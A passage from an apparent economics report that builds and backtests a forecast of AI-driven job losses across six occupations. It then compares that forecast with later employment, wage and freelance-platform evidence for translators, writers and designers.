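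A forecaster could apply the idea by asking raters to cross out the tasks that AI can do and then judge whether an employer would still pay someone to do the rest, or would give it to a colleague. The raters should do this before looking at any employment data, because it is easy to find judgement in a job that they know has survived.

### Estimating demand elasticity

Elasticity is the least certain number in the formula. The direct way to estimate it is to find a past change in price and see how much more people bought:

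ε = ln(quantity after ÷ quantity before) ÷ ln(price before ÷ price after)

Suppose new software cut the price of subtitles from $10 to $7 a minute, and orders rose by 40 per cent. The estimated elasticity of demand is ln(1.4) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 7) = 0.94. But if the growth of online video would have raised orders by 20 per cent anyway, the lower price accounts for a rise of only about 17 per cent, and the elasticity is 0.43. With s = 0.3 and m = 0.6 as before, the forecast job loss for subtitlers rises from 16 per cent to 24 per cent. The method also requires a price change caused by a change in production costs. If prices fell because customers lost interest, the calculation would not measure how customers respond to lower prices.

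Few occupations have suitable price data, so a forecaster usually has to judge how much more people would buy if prices fell. Bessen (2019) uses cloth to explain why this matters. Households buy a first set of clothes even when cloth is expensive, but they buy curtains only once it is cheap. As the price falls, people buy cloth for more uses, until they have most of what they want and a further cut does little to increase demand.

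Bessen fitted a demand curve based on this idea to long historical records for three American industries.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. By the late twentieth century, better machines mostly reduced employment. The number of production workers in the textile industry's main branch fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although imports also contributed.

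Bessen calls these elasticities "very rough". His curves fit the data closely, but this is weak evidence for the model because prices, incomes and consumption all followed long trends that many curves could fit. The model also leaves out competing products. It is more useful for judging whether an occupation's market resembles cotton in 1810 or in 1995 than for precise estimates. Most online videos have no professional subtitles, so a lower price could create a lot of new work for subtitlers. The number of court hearings hardly depends on the price of a transcript.

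OpenAI's jobs transition framework rates demand elasticity for more than 900 occupations, along with exposure and the need for a human. OpenAI checked the framework against data on how people use ChatGPT. Those data can show which tasks people give to AI, but not how much more customers buy when the price falls, so they can't confirm the elasticity ratings.

Elasticity estimates from single firms are usually too high for this purpose, because a firm that cuts its prices takes some of its extra customers from rivals. Banks took years to open their extra branches, and new firms often create jobs later than established firms cut them, so a forecast for the next two or three years should use a lower elasticity than one for the next twenty.

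A forecaster should try a range of elasticities and see whether the order of occupations changes. Suppose AI saves 30 per cent of subtitlers' labour and 15 per cent of indexers' labour, and wages are 60 per cent of costs in both. At an elasticity of 0.5, subtitlers lose 23 per cent of their jobs and indexers lose 11 per cent. At 1.5, the losses are 6 and 2 per cent. The ranges overlap, but subtitlers lose more whenever the two elasticities are equal. If the indexers' elasticity is 0.5, the order reverses only when the subtitlers' is above about 1.2. A forecaster who knows only that both markets are fairly saturated can therefore rank subtitlers first.

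## Ranking six occupations with the evidence of early 2023

In spring 2023, ChatGPT was about five months old and no employment data could yet show its effects. The forecast below uses what was already available: exposure scores, wages, the history of adoption and the rules then in force. It predicts the order of losses among six creative and service occupations by November 2026, which is year 4 counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

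### The inputs

An asterisk marks a judgement, a rounded estimate or a stand-in for a missing figure. Most of the table has one.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Median wage, 2022 | Self-employed | Employers | Licence or union | Demand elasticity (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.824 | $54,000\* | 25%\* | Mixed\* | Certification for some legal and medical work\* | 0.6 (0.3–1.2)\* |
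| Writers and authors | 0.825 | $73,000\* | 65%\* | Small, highly digital\* | Union for screenwriters\* | 0.6 (0.3–1.2)\* |
| Graphic designers | 0.50 | $58,000\* | 20%\* | Small, highly digital\* | Almost none\* | 0.6 (0.3–1.2)\* |
| Customer service representatives | 0.56\* | $38,000\* | 0%\* | Large, highly digital\* | Little\* | 0.2 (0.1–0.4)\* |
| Bank tellers | 0.16\* | $36,000\* | 0%\* | Large, highly digital\* | Little\* | 0.2 (0.1–0.4)\* |
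| Mental health counsellors | 0.43\* | $50,000\* | 10%\* | Small, less digital\* | State licences | 0.6 (0.3–1.2)\* |

The exposure scores give half credit for software that nobody had built yet. The scores for translators and writers are the human ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published. The scores for customer service representatives and graphic designers come from Singulariki, a website that compiles public data about occupations. Its page *Customer Service Representatives* rounds the same study's scores to 0.1 with no credit for added software, 0.6 with half credit and 1.0 with full credit. The half-credit score is the average of the other two, so it must lie between 0.55 and 0.575 before rounding, and the forecast uses 0.56. *Graphic Designers* gives 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0, so designers in early 2023 could be rated as unexposed or completely exposed, depending on how much credit the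 forecaster gave to image generators and other added tools. Neither page makes clear whether people or GPT-4 did the rating.

For tellers and counsellors, the table uses the average score of their "job zone", a group of occupations that need similar preparation. This average is a crude substitute for an occupation's own score. Eloundou and colleagues list tellers in the same zone as customer service representatives, who score 0.56, but the zone's average is 0.16. Replacing the tellers' 0.16 with a more sensible guess would let the forecaster partly choose the result, so the forecast keeps the average and tests a higher value later.

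The wages and self-employment shares approximate 2022 levels. The forecast delays adoption slightly for pay under $40,000 and speeds it up for pay over $60,000. Later wages would have changed the forecast, because by May 2024 the median wage had risen above $40,000 for customer service representatives ($42,830) and above $60,000 for designers ($61,300).

The judgements about employers rest partly on which industries employ each occupation. In May 2024, finance, insurance and retail employed about 35 per cent of customer service representatives, and professional services employed 38 per cent of designers. A strict backtest would exclude these shares because they date from after early 2023, but they probably change slowly. O*NET OnLine's *Mental Health Counselors* lists two licensed titles and "case manager" among the occupation's common job titles, so licensing may not cover everyone in the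 occupation.

Nobody had good elasticities for these occupations, so the forecast uses only two values, both low because it covers four years. It assigns 0.2 to support queries and teller visits, which mostly follow from something the customer has already bought, and 0.6 to services that people buy for their own sake.

### Three rankings

On exposure alone, writers and translators tie for first place, because a gap of 0.001 is too small to be meaningful. Customer service representatives come third, followed by designers, counsellors and tellers.

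The second ranking adds cost and type of employer, which requires a diffusion curve. The internet at work provides the starting point: 26 per cent of employed people used it there after five years and 42 per cent after six. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, those figures give a speed of about 0.7 and a midpoint of 6.5 years. Three predictors then move the midpoint:

- Employer size and technology. The gap in AI use between the largest and mid-sized US firms in 2016–2018 (5.5 against 3.1 per cent) is worth about 0.9 years on a curve with a speed of 0.7. The forecast therefore moves the midpoint one year earlier for large, digital employers and half a year earlier for small, digital ones. It adds a year for small employers with little technology.
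- Labour cost. The midpoint comes half a year earlier for high pay and half a year later for low pay. The shift is small because the historical evidence mostly concerns changes in pay for the same work, not differences between occupations.
- Freelance clients. A client who stops commissioning a freelancer skips the kind of preparation that took AT&T two or three years per exchange, so the midpoint for freelance work is 2.5 years earlier.

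The third ranking caps adoption to account for regulation, then adds the effect of demand on employment. The cap for counsellors is 0.4, which assumes that licensing covers three quarters of their work and blocks AI in 80 per cent of that. Translators, writers and designers get a cap of 0.9, because certification, a possible screenwriters' deal or the wish to own a copyright might protect a little of their work. The other two occupations have no cap. The ranking also assumes, as another judgement, that wages are 80 per cent of the cost of output in every occupation.

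Here is the full calculation for writers and authors.

1. Employers' midpoint: 6.5 − 0.5 for technology − 0.5 for high pay = 5.5 years.
2. Freelance clients' midpoint: 6.5 − 2.5 = 4 years.
3. Employers using AI by year 4: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.7 × (4 − 5.5))) = 26 per cent. With the midpoint still at 6.5, it would have been 15 per cent.
4. Freelance clients using AI by year 4: 50 per cent, because that year is their midpoint.
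5. Adoption for the whole occupation: 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 26 = 42 per cent.
6. Labour saved: AI halves the time for exposed tasks, so the saving is 0.825 × 0.5 × 0.42, or about 17 per cent.
7. After the cap for regulation: 0.9 × 17.1 = 15.4 per cent.
8. After demand: (1 − 0.154) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.154)^(−0.6) = 0.915, a fall of 8.5 per cent in paid work.

The same steps give the following results, with ranks in brackets.

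| Occupation | Exposure alone | Adoption by year 4 | Labour saved, given cost and employer | Change in paid work, with regulation and demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.825 (1.5) | 42% | 17.1% (1) | −8.5% (1) |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.824 (1.5) | 24% | 9.7% (2) | −4.7% (2.5) |
| Customer service representatives | 0.56 (3) | 20% | 5.5% (4) | −4.7% (2.5) |
| Graphic designers | 0.50 (4) | 26% | 6.5% (3) | −3.1% (4) |
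| Bank tellers | 0.16 (6) | 20% | 1.6% (6) | −1.3% (5) |
| Mental health counsellors | 0.43 (5) | 12% | 2.6% (5) | −0.5% (6) |

Writers and translators rank differently once type of employer is considered, because far more writers are freelancers. Type of employer also moves designers ahead of customer service representatives. Considering demand puts the representatives back ahead of designers, since cheaper design should bring in more new orders than cheaper support brings in new queries. Counsellors drop to last place mainly because they need a licence to practise.

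This work changes the order surprisingly little. The rank correlation between the first and third rankings is 0.90, so a test on six occupations can hardly show which of the two methods is better. The second ranking differs from the first mostly in the middle, where the estimates are close together.

### Halving and doubling the inputs

The next table shows what happens to the third ranking when only one input changes. "Agents" are customer service representatives.

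| Input | Value used | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved on exposed tasks | 50% | No change | Translators second |
| Starting midpoint | 6.5 years | Agents second | Translators second |
| Speed of adoption | 0.7 | Agents second | Translators second, designers third, agents fourth |
| Head start of freelance clients | 2.5 years | Agents second | Translators second |
| Shifts for employer size and technology | Up to 1 year | Translators second | Agents second |
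| Shifts for pay | 0.5 years | Agents second | Translators second |
| Translators' self-employed share | 25% | Agents second | Translators second |
| Tellers' exposure | 0.16 | No change | No change |
| Counsellors' exposure | 0.43 | No change | No change |
| All six elasticities | 0.2 or 0.6 | Translators second | Agents first, then tellers, writers, translators, designers, counsellors |

Almost any change breaks the tie for second place, but which occupation moves ahead depends on the change, so the forecast gives no reliable order for that pair. Writers stay first and counsellors last in nearly every case.

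Elasticity is the exception. If all six elasticities double, customer service representatives lose 3.8 per cent of their work and no other occupation loses more than about 1 per cent. With the other inputs unchanged, writers rank first only if their own elasticity is below about 0.9. The forecast therefore depends less on exactly how fast employers adopt AI than on whether people commission much more writing when it becomes cheaper.

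The demand formula also tends to overstate demand for freelancers, because a client who drafts articles with a chatbot may want many more articles and still commission none. If freelancers get no extra work, the predicted fall rises to 13.9 per cent for writers and 6.8 per cent for translators, which puts translators clearly second.

Doubling the tellers' exposure score also doesn't test it severely enough. If the score were 0.56, the same as for customer service representatives, tellers would join the tie for second, because all their other inputs have the same effect. Some later evidence supports such a score. Singulariki's *Bank Tellers and Related Clerks* gives tellers 0.58 on a 2025 International Labour Organization scale, the same as contact centre clerks. A forecaster in early 2023 couldn't have seen that figure, but could have noticed that an average covering both tellers and hospital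 orderlies was a poor guide to either.

### Other composite forecasts

OpenAI's April 2026 framework covers 921 occupations and uses much the same factors. Richmond combines exposure, demand elasticity and "human necessity", meaning that the work needs a person for physical, legal or relational reasons. He sorts occupations into four categories instead of ranking them. About 18 per cent of US jobs are at higher risk of automation, 24 per cent will be reorganised, 12 per cent could grow and 46 per cent face less immediate change.

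Versions of GPT-5.4 supplied the judgements about human necessity and elasticity. To judge elasticity, the model read a description of each occupation's output and estimated how much more of it people would buy over two to three years if its price fell by 10 per cent. This at least applies the same method to all 921 unknown numbers. Richmond calls the results largely consistent with published estimates, but the model's estimate for teachers was between 0.3 and 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin found 0.72. An error of that size would be enough to reorder the middle of the ranking above.

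The two methods disagree most about graphic designers. The framework rates them among the most elastic occupations, and Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* lists graphic design among the fields that could grow. With the inputs used here, designers gain work only if their elasticity is above about 1.3, and the table puts it at 0.6. The methods roughly agree on counsellors, since OpenAI names them as a job that could grow and the ranking above puts them last for losses. Among jobs that involve text, Morningstar reports that editing is among the riskiest fields, while technical writers fall into the group that will be reorganised.

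Use of ChatGPT covers 23.8 per cent of task time in Richmond's high-risk jobs, 22.7 per cent in the jobs expected to grow, and 6.4 per cent in those with less immediate change. It therefore separates exposed work from unexposed work, but barely separates the jobs that should shrink from those that should expand. Human necessity and elasticity are supposed to add that second distinction, so these figures are not good support for the framework.

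Applying the framework to early 2023 can't serve as a backtest, even with old exposure scores. A model released years later may have been trained on reports of which occupations were losing work, and its estimates of elasticity could reflect that.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, add the speed of adoption to task scores. They cover 236 occupations in five US metropolitan regions. Each occupation's score is

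score = sum over tasks of (task weight × AI capability × workflow coverage × regional adoption)

Workflow coverage starts at 1 and falls by 20 to 40 per cent for each obstacle a task presents, such as negotiation or physical presence. Regional adoption follows a logistic curve, and by 2027 it is about 0.84 in the San Francisco Bay Area and 0.50 in New York. Two invented occupations whose other terms come to 0.5 and 0.4 would then score 0.42 and 0.34 in San Francisco, and 0.25 and 0.20 in New York. Their order is the same in both places because every occupation in a region gets the same adoption figure. The adoption term can therefore help to forecast where and when AI spreads, but not which occupation it displaces first.

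Gupta and Kumar's 20 highest scores for San Francisco in 2027 are all 0.42 or 0.43, and judges are near the top. They acknowledge that the score ignores judges' constitutional protection. The score also finds obstacles by searching for keywords, so credit analysts, who rank first, receive no deductions. A wider list of keywords would have penalised 4 of their 11 tasks. Across 296 pairs of occupation and region, the scores had almost no correlation with employment growth from 2023 to 2024 (ρ = −0.04). Gupta and Kumar argue that this was too early for displacement to show, and they predicted a correlation stronger than −0.15 for the following year.

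*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* estimates that AI will expose 84 million jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean within one year and 132 million within ten. A forecaster could use such estimates to raise exposure scores over time, but would still need a separate estimate of adoption.

The official US projections rely much more on history. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the agency assumes that technology will progress roughly as it has before and adjusts its projections only where there is convincing evidence for a change. BLS used exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, then considered productivity, replacement of labour and possible growth in demand, so two equally exposed occupations can be projected to move in opposite directions. TechInformed reports that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the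 highest exposure category, but BLS projects a 5 per cent fall for the first by 2035 and growth of nearly 4 per cent for the second. Because the method is based on past trends, its projections will tend to be late if AI breaks with them.

### Errors that the sensitivity table can't show

A composite forecast can count one predictor twice. Large employers also tend to be technology-intensive, so the forecast gives them a single shift for both traits. Double counting is harder to avoid for counsellors, because the exposure score may already reflect some of what the licence cap is meant to add. Eloundou and colleagues give counselling as an example of a task that raters found hard to label because of rules or norms. Without the cap, counsellors lose 1.4 per cent of their work and swap places with tellers in the ranking.

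The half credit for unbuilt software raises the same problem. Eloundou and colleagues chose half credit to allow for the extra investment such software needs, and the later midpoints for employers allow for integration again. With full credit, customer service representatives come second and designers third. Translators drop to fourth because a plain chatbot could already do most of what AI could do for translation, so full credit adds little to their score.

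Occupation averages also hide differences between employees and freelancers. The forecast for writers combines a fall of 5.2 per cent among employees with one of 10.3 per cent among freelancers. For translators, the figures are 2.9 and 10.3 per cent. In a survey that covers only employees, writers would rank barely ahead of customer service representatives, and translators well behind them. Someone who tested the forecast against that survey could therefore reject it even if all its numbers were right.

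The decimals also suggest more precision than the calculation has. Before rounding, the two occupations tied for second differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point, but several inputs could be wrong by half. The percentages are useful for seeing which gaps are large. The 8.5 per cent for writers is not a reliable prediction of job losses, because it depends on an adoption speed based on the internet's and a time saving taken from a rating rubric.

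Hindsight is the most serious danger, because restricting every input to early 2023 doesn't remove it. Someone had to choose the predictors, and by late 2026 anyone interested in the subject had read about freelancers losing work to chatbots. The studies of maize, telephones and robots contain little about freelancers, and Eloundou and colleagues mention them only in passing, speculating that writers might become freelancers before AI automates their work. A forecaster in 2023 could have reasoned from integration costs to freelance clients, but might well not have. Without the 2.5-year head start, customer service representatives rank first, with a fall of 4.7 per cent, and writers second, with 3.7 per cent. If writers turn out to have lost the most, the ranking may have been right partly because of a predictor that only looked obvious later.

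A fair test would compare the number of tellers with its own earlier trend. If that number kept falling at its 2007–2022 rate, it would drop by another 14 per cent in four years without any generative AI, ten times the fall that the forecast attributes to the technology. A raw count of jobs could therefore put tellers at the top of the list for reasons unrelated to generative AI.

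## Testing the ranking on creative and language work

The forecast from early 2023 ranked writers ahead of translators and translators ahead of graphic designers. Exposure scores alone gave nearly the same order, except that writers and translators tied, so comparing workers within one occupation is a better way to test the other predictors. Employed and freelance translators have the same exposure score, but the forecast loss of work by November 2026 was 10.3 per cent for freelancers and 2.9 per cent for employees.

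### Translators

Interpreters and translators held 78,300 jobs in the United States in 2023, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. O\*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* gives 75,300 for 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 for 2025. The self-employed share fell from 32 to 28 per cent between 2023 and 2025, so the totals for those two years can be roughly split between self-employed workers and employees.

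| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 25,100 | 20,700 | −17% |
| Employees | 53,200 | 53,200 | 0% |
| All | 78,300 | 73,900 | −6% |

Nearly the whole loss fell on the self-employed, as forecast. The size of that loss is uncertain. The published shares are rounded, so it could be anywhere from 15 to 20 per cent. Counts of the self-employed also usually come from the monthly household survey, which would include only about six respondents from a group of 20,700 people.

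Employed translators fared worse in earlier years. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak, based on data that cover only employees. If the number of employed translators barely changed after 2023, most of that fall came before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and Google Translate is a likelier cause.

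In 2025, Llanos-Paredes and Frey tested this by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Translator employment did worse where people showed more interest in the app. Such places may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable to isolate differences in use unrelated to the local job market. This analysis supported the result, as did placebo tests, which look for an effect where machine translation shouldn't have one.

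Frey, in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, estimates the effect at about 28,000 fewer translator jobs by 2023 than the country would otherwise have had. That means 78,300 jobs that year instead of about 106,300, a shortfall of about 26 per cent. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a slight rise in use of Google Translate went with a 0.71 per cent drop in job growth, but it doesn't define "slight". Most of the 28,000 jobs were never created, so few people would have noticed the loss. A forecaster in early 2023 who knew about this slowdown could have ranked translators high without an exposure score.

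Freelance data also show translation work falling after the release of automated tools. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of an online marketplace by Yilmaz and others, who estimated the effect of Google Translate from its arrival in different language pairs at different times. Transactions for routine translations fell by 13 to 20 per cent. *AI and Jobs* (2023) matched translators with similar freelancers in construction design, 2,276 people in all, and found that translators accepted 9 per cent fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release. The Financial Times cites a much larger fall of almost 50 per cent in new translation projects over two years, but that figure has no comparison group and so includes any general decline in freelance work.

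Job counts also don't show the fall in rates. Many agencies have switched to post-editing, in which a machine translates the text and a freelancer corrects it. A subtitle translator told the Financial Times that one big agency had paid $5 per minute of video and now paid $1.50. To earn the same per hour, he would have to finish in 30 per cent of the time. If correcting a translation takes half as long as writing one, his hourly earnings fall by 40 per cent. Another translator said that agencies in legal, financial and academic translation cut their rates per word by about half. These are individual accounts, so they are weak evidence of the average rate.

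*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that agencies treat the machine translation as mostly finished, which justifies paying for less of the translator's time and skill. Some experienced translators now refuse this work, and some companies have started to skip the human check. The forecast assumed constant wages, so it could not represent a translator who keeps working for much less money.

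Official pay figures don't show how common this is because they exclude the self-employed. Employed interpreters and translators had a median wage of $60,170 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. The Financial Times says their typical pay is now below the national average, presumably because it compares that pay with the mean, which high earners pull up.

### Writers

US writers and authors held 140,300 jobs in 2025, down 7 per cent from 151,200 in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*. The forecast was a fall of 8.5 per cent by late 2026. The close match is partly luck, because the forecast covers only the effect of AI, while the count reflects everything that affected writers' jobs. Writers lost about 2.5 per cent of their jobs a year and translators almost 3 per cent. These rates are nearly equal, as predicted from exposure scores, whereas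 the full forecast was for writers to lose nearly twice as much as translators.

About 65 per cent of writers work for themselves, so the median wage of $76,910 for employed writers leaves out most of the occupation. The best evidence on the self-employed comes from three studies of freelance platforms: *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) and *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025).

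| Study | Sample | Compared with | Effect after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | About 80,000 Upwork freelancers, January 2022 to April 2023 | Freelancers in less affected occupations | Writers: 2% fewer jobs, 5.2% lower earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | 1.2 million posts on one global platform, July 2021 to July 2023 | Posts for data entry, video and audio work | Writing: 30% fewer posts |
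| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts on a leading platform, in 116 groups of skills | The trend expected without ChatGPT | Writing, translation and similar skills: 20–50% less demand |

The gap between 2 and 30 per cent is smaller than it looks. Most Upwork freelancers start no new job in a given month, and Hui and colleagues handled these zeros with a function similar to a logarithm, which turns no jobs into 0 and one job into 0.88. Suppose 120 out of 1,000 freelancers start one job each in a month, and later only 108 do. The transformed average drops by about 0.01, which looks like a 1 per cent fall, although the number of jobs has fallen by 10 per cent.

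Two of their other results imply a larger effect. A writer's chance of starting any job in a month fell by about a tenth, and those who found work started 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together, these imply that the average writer started roughly 14 per cent fewer jobs a month. The true fall may be larger, because the sample excludes freelancers whose profiles were no longer active in April 2023. The weakness of the 30 per cent figure is that it counts job posts, and clients on that platform award as few as a quarter of them.

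Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with better records and higher past earnings tended to lose more, and suggest that AI may have helped less experienced freelancers produce work nearly as good as theirs. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest decline in jobs lasting one to three weeks, which clients can most easily replace with a few sessions on a chatbot.

### Designers, illustrators and voice actors

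Graphic designers have mostly kept their jobs. Data USA, a site that compiles official statistics, counts 278,000 in the 2024 workforce, 0.3 per cent more than a year earlier. Arizona State University's careers site lists 262,700 jobs in 2025 and projects 5.9 per cent growth by 2035. The two counts differ too much to treat as a series, so the lower 2025 figure doesn't show a fall. Median pay rose from $61,300 in May 2024 to $62,960 a year later. After inflation, it was 1.2 per cent lower than in 2015, according to Adobe's *Economic state of creative professions*.

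The freelance studies suggest that designers did worse than this. Hui and colleagues found that the 2022 releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had almost the same effects on design and art as ChatGPT's release had on writing. Demirci and colleagues found that graphic design posts fell 18 per cent relative to their comparison group.

The result for design is much more fragile than the one for writing, though. Anyone can repeat the comparison in several ways using the averages and shares that Demirci and colleagues publish.

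| Change in posts | Writing | Graphic design |
|---|---|---|
| Without a comparison group | −39% | −30% |
| Relative to data entry, video and audio | −30% | −19% |
| Relative to data entry alone | −22% | −10% |
| Relative to all three, with every post weighted equally | −29% | −1% |

The upper three rows are rough conversions from averages that weight each country equally, regardless of how many posts it has. If every post is weighted equally instead, the countries with the most clients have more influence, and writing still falls sharply but design barely falls. This may explain how a large fall on the platform can occur alongside steady employment in the United States.

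Many designers also use the tools themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 11 in design and media, ten used generative AI and seven said it was replacing work. One graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes. Of the nine in marketing and writing, six used AI and four said it was replacing work. The groups are too small to rank, but the interviews show that a freelancer can gain from the tool while losing clients to it.

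Official statistics count illustrators as fine artists, a category that also includes painters and sculptors. Median pay for fine artists was $55,490 in May 2025. Adobe calculates that this was 12.1 per cent lower than in 2015 after inflation. Designers did far better over the same period. The fall is consistent with AI hurting illustrators, but it isn't good evidence of it, because the figures cover other artists too and most of the decade came before image generators.

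Voice actors are even harder to judge, because US statistics group them with other actors. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for audio services fell by only about 7 per cent, but this category mostly covers production and sound design, and the data end in July 2023, before many of today's voice generators came out. The Hollywood agreements protect some voice actors, but not those who record for clients the agreements don't cover. This evidence is too limited to test either the exposure scores or the fuller forecast.

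### Clients who stopped buying

A client who wants a logo can try an image generator in an afternoon and decide not to hire anyone, with none of the preparation that AT&T's exchanges needed. The client has no severance to pay or order system to connect, and doesn't need a large firm's budget. *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (Stephany, 2026) gives speeches, documents and logos as examples of work that people once bought on platforms and now give to ChatGPT. Employees are harder to replace this way because, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out, their contracts are slow to change and cover a mix of tasks, including meetings and managing people.

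The most direct evidence on clients comes from payment records. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracked how much companies that pay their bills through Ramp spent on seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and on the AI providers OpenAI and Anthropic. More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025.

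Some of these clients would have stopped buying anyway. If a fifth of the remaining clients normally stopped each year, 49 per cent would have stopped after three years even without AI. Stevens doesn't report how many clients stopped in a typical three-year period before ChatGPT, so the reported figure alone is weak evidence of substitution.

Stevens therefore compared companies by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. By 2025, the most reliant group had cut that share by 15 percentage points more than the least reliant group. It had also raised the share it spent on AI by 0.8 points more, and had started earlier. Stevens estimates that the most reliant group added about $0.03 of AI spending for each $1 it cut from freelance work, compared with $0.30 in the next group.

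The $0.03 probably understates the cost of replacing a freelancer. It leaves out AI bought from Google or Microsoft, the engineers who set up the tools and the time company staff spend on the work. Suppose a freelancer used to charge $100 for an article. If an employee who costs $40 an hour now spends half an hour writing it with a chatbot, the replacement costs $23, of which only $3 is counted as AI spending. The client still saves $77, but human work worth a fifth of the freelancer's fee remains, and an employee now does it.

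An earlier trend is most likely to mislead in the most reliant group. That group's spending on marketplaces was significantly higher in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so it may have been falling before ChatGPT existed. Companies that spend unusually heavily on freelancers in one quarter often spend less later because a project has ended. In the middle group, the result is statistically significant only in the last quarter of the data. Stevens also works for Ramp, which owns the data, so outside researchers can't easily check the result.

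Despite these problems, the study is useful for forecasting. The companies with the most to save moved first, as in earlier automation. But this time a company could have a lot to save without being large, because the savings depended on the share of its budget that went to freelancers.

### A slump after the pandemic

Falling demand for freelancers might have little to do with AI. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2025) notes that freelance platforms grew quickly after the pandemic began, and some of that growth was likely to reverse. Short contracts are also among the first things clients cut when business is poor. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that ChatGPT displaced demand on a freelance platform, but also describes this kind of work as especially vulnerable to swings in outside demand.

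Average posts fell in all eight kinds of work on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, so there was clearly a general decline. If data entry, video and audio show what would have happened without AI, that decline accounts for about a quarter of the fall in writing posts and two fifths of the fall in design posts. Using data entry alone as the comparison raises those shares to about half and two thirds. But data entry may itself have lost work to AI, in which case the higher shares overstate the effect of the general decline.

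A slump explains the results of Teutloff and colleagues less well. They found that total demand rose after ChatGPT came out, and that all of the growth was in skills that AI either complemented or left alone. Demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24 per cent, and demand for people who build AI chatbots nearly tripled. One weakness is that the study used GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, to classify which skills AI could replace. The model's training data may have included reports about which freelancers were already struggling.

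The timing is also evidence against explaining the decline as a post-pandemic slump. In the Ramp data, total spending on freelance marketplaces grew until 2024 and then began to shrink, which is late for a correction after the pandemic. The marketplaces' share of spending had been falling since 2021, largely because companies were spending more on other things. Demirci and colleagues also report that job posts fell further in the kinds of work that people more often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT".

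Hui and colleagues compared freelancers with their own results in the same months of the previous year. This accounts for holidays and other seasonal patterns, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of a slump, which would also lower the later year's results. Their finding that design work fell after the image generators came out and writing work fell after ChatGPT is better evidence, because a single slump should not produce declines that match two release dates. But the image generators came out in the months when US interest rates began to rise, so a slump could still explain the fall in design work.

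In every comparison, writing shows a loss of at least a fifth that a general slump can't explain. A slump could explain most of the fall in design, and perhaps nearly all of it in the largest markets.

### How the predictors did

Type of employer was the best predictor. It correctly predicted that self-employed translators would lose work while employees kept their jobs, a difference that exposure scores can't capture. It was less accurate when comparing occupations. Writers are more than twice as likely as translators to be self-employed, but the two occupations shrank at similar rates. The forecast may not have accounted for agencies, which buy much of freelancers' translation work and could switch a whole pool of translators to post-editing at once.

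The exposure ranking also held. Writers and translators had nearly equal scores and nearly equal losses, and designers had lower scores and smaller losses. The correct placement of designers is partly an accident of giving half credit for unbuilt software, since a different credit could have put their score anywhere from 0 to 1. The exposure scores also didn't predict that translators' rates would fall so far ahead of their numbers.

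Labour cost failed as a predictor of displacement. Employed designers earn slightly more than employed translators but lost fewer jobs. Better-paid freelancers did lose more on Upwork, but the short jobs that declined most on the platform Teutloff and colleagues studied were probably not the expensive ones. When the replacement costs a few cents for each dollar it saves, switching is worthwhile at nearly any fee.

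In most freelance work, small clients switched to AI before large ones, contrary to the rule that large employers go first, because they had nothing to integrate and could stop hiring freelancers at once. The rule still applied to translation agencies, which had enough volume to rebuild their process around machine translation. Technology intensity could not really be tested, since anyone who hires through an online platform already works digitally.

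The data allow only a weak test of whether regulation protects jobs. Most US states require certification for court interpreters, and federal rules call for human review of critical medical translations. Hospitals employed about 4,700 interpreters and translators in 2023 and about 5,200 in 2025. The increase is consistent with a protective effect, but rounding in the published shares could account for all of it.

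Demand for writing and translation had low elasticity, as predicted. Clients may well be producing more text than before, but they have not hired enough people to make up for the work they took away. Steady employment among designers has two possible explanations. Demand for design may be highly elastic, as OpenAI's framework suggests, or image generators may not yet be good enough for most paid design work. Output per designer would help distinguish between them, since it should have risen sharply if cheaper design is creating new orders and hardly at all if clients are still waiting for better tools.

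## Testing the ranking on service and office work

Hardly any customer service representatives or bank tellers are self-employed, and only about a tenth of mental health counsellors are. The speed at which clients drop freelancers mattered a great deal for writers and translators, but it can't explain what happened to these three occupations.

| Occupation | Earlier count | Latest count | Change | Full forecast for November 2026 |
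|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives (full-time employees) | 2,097,000 (2022) | 1,928,000 (2025) | −8% | −4.7% |
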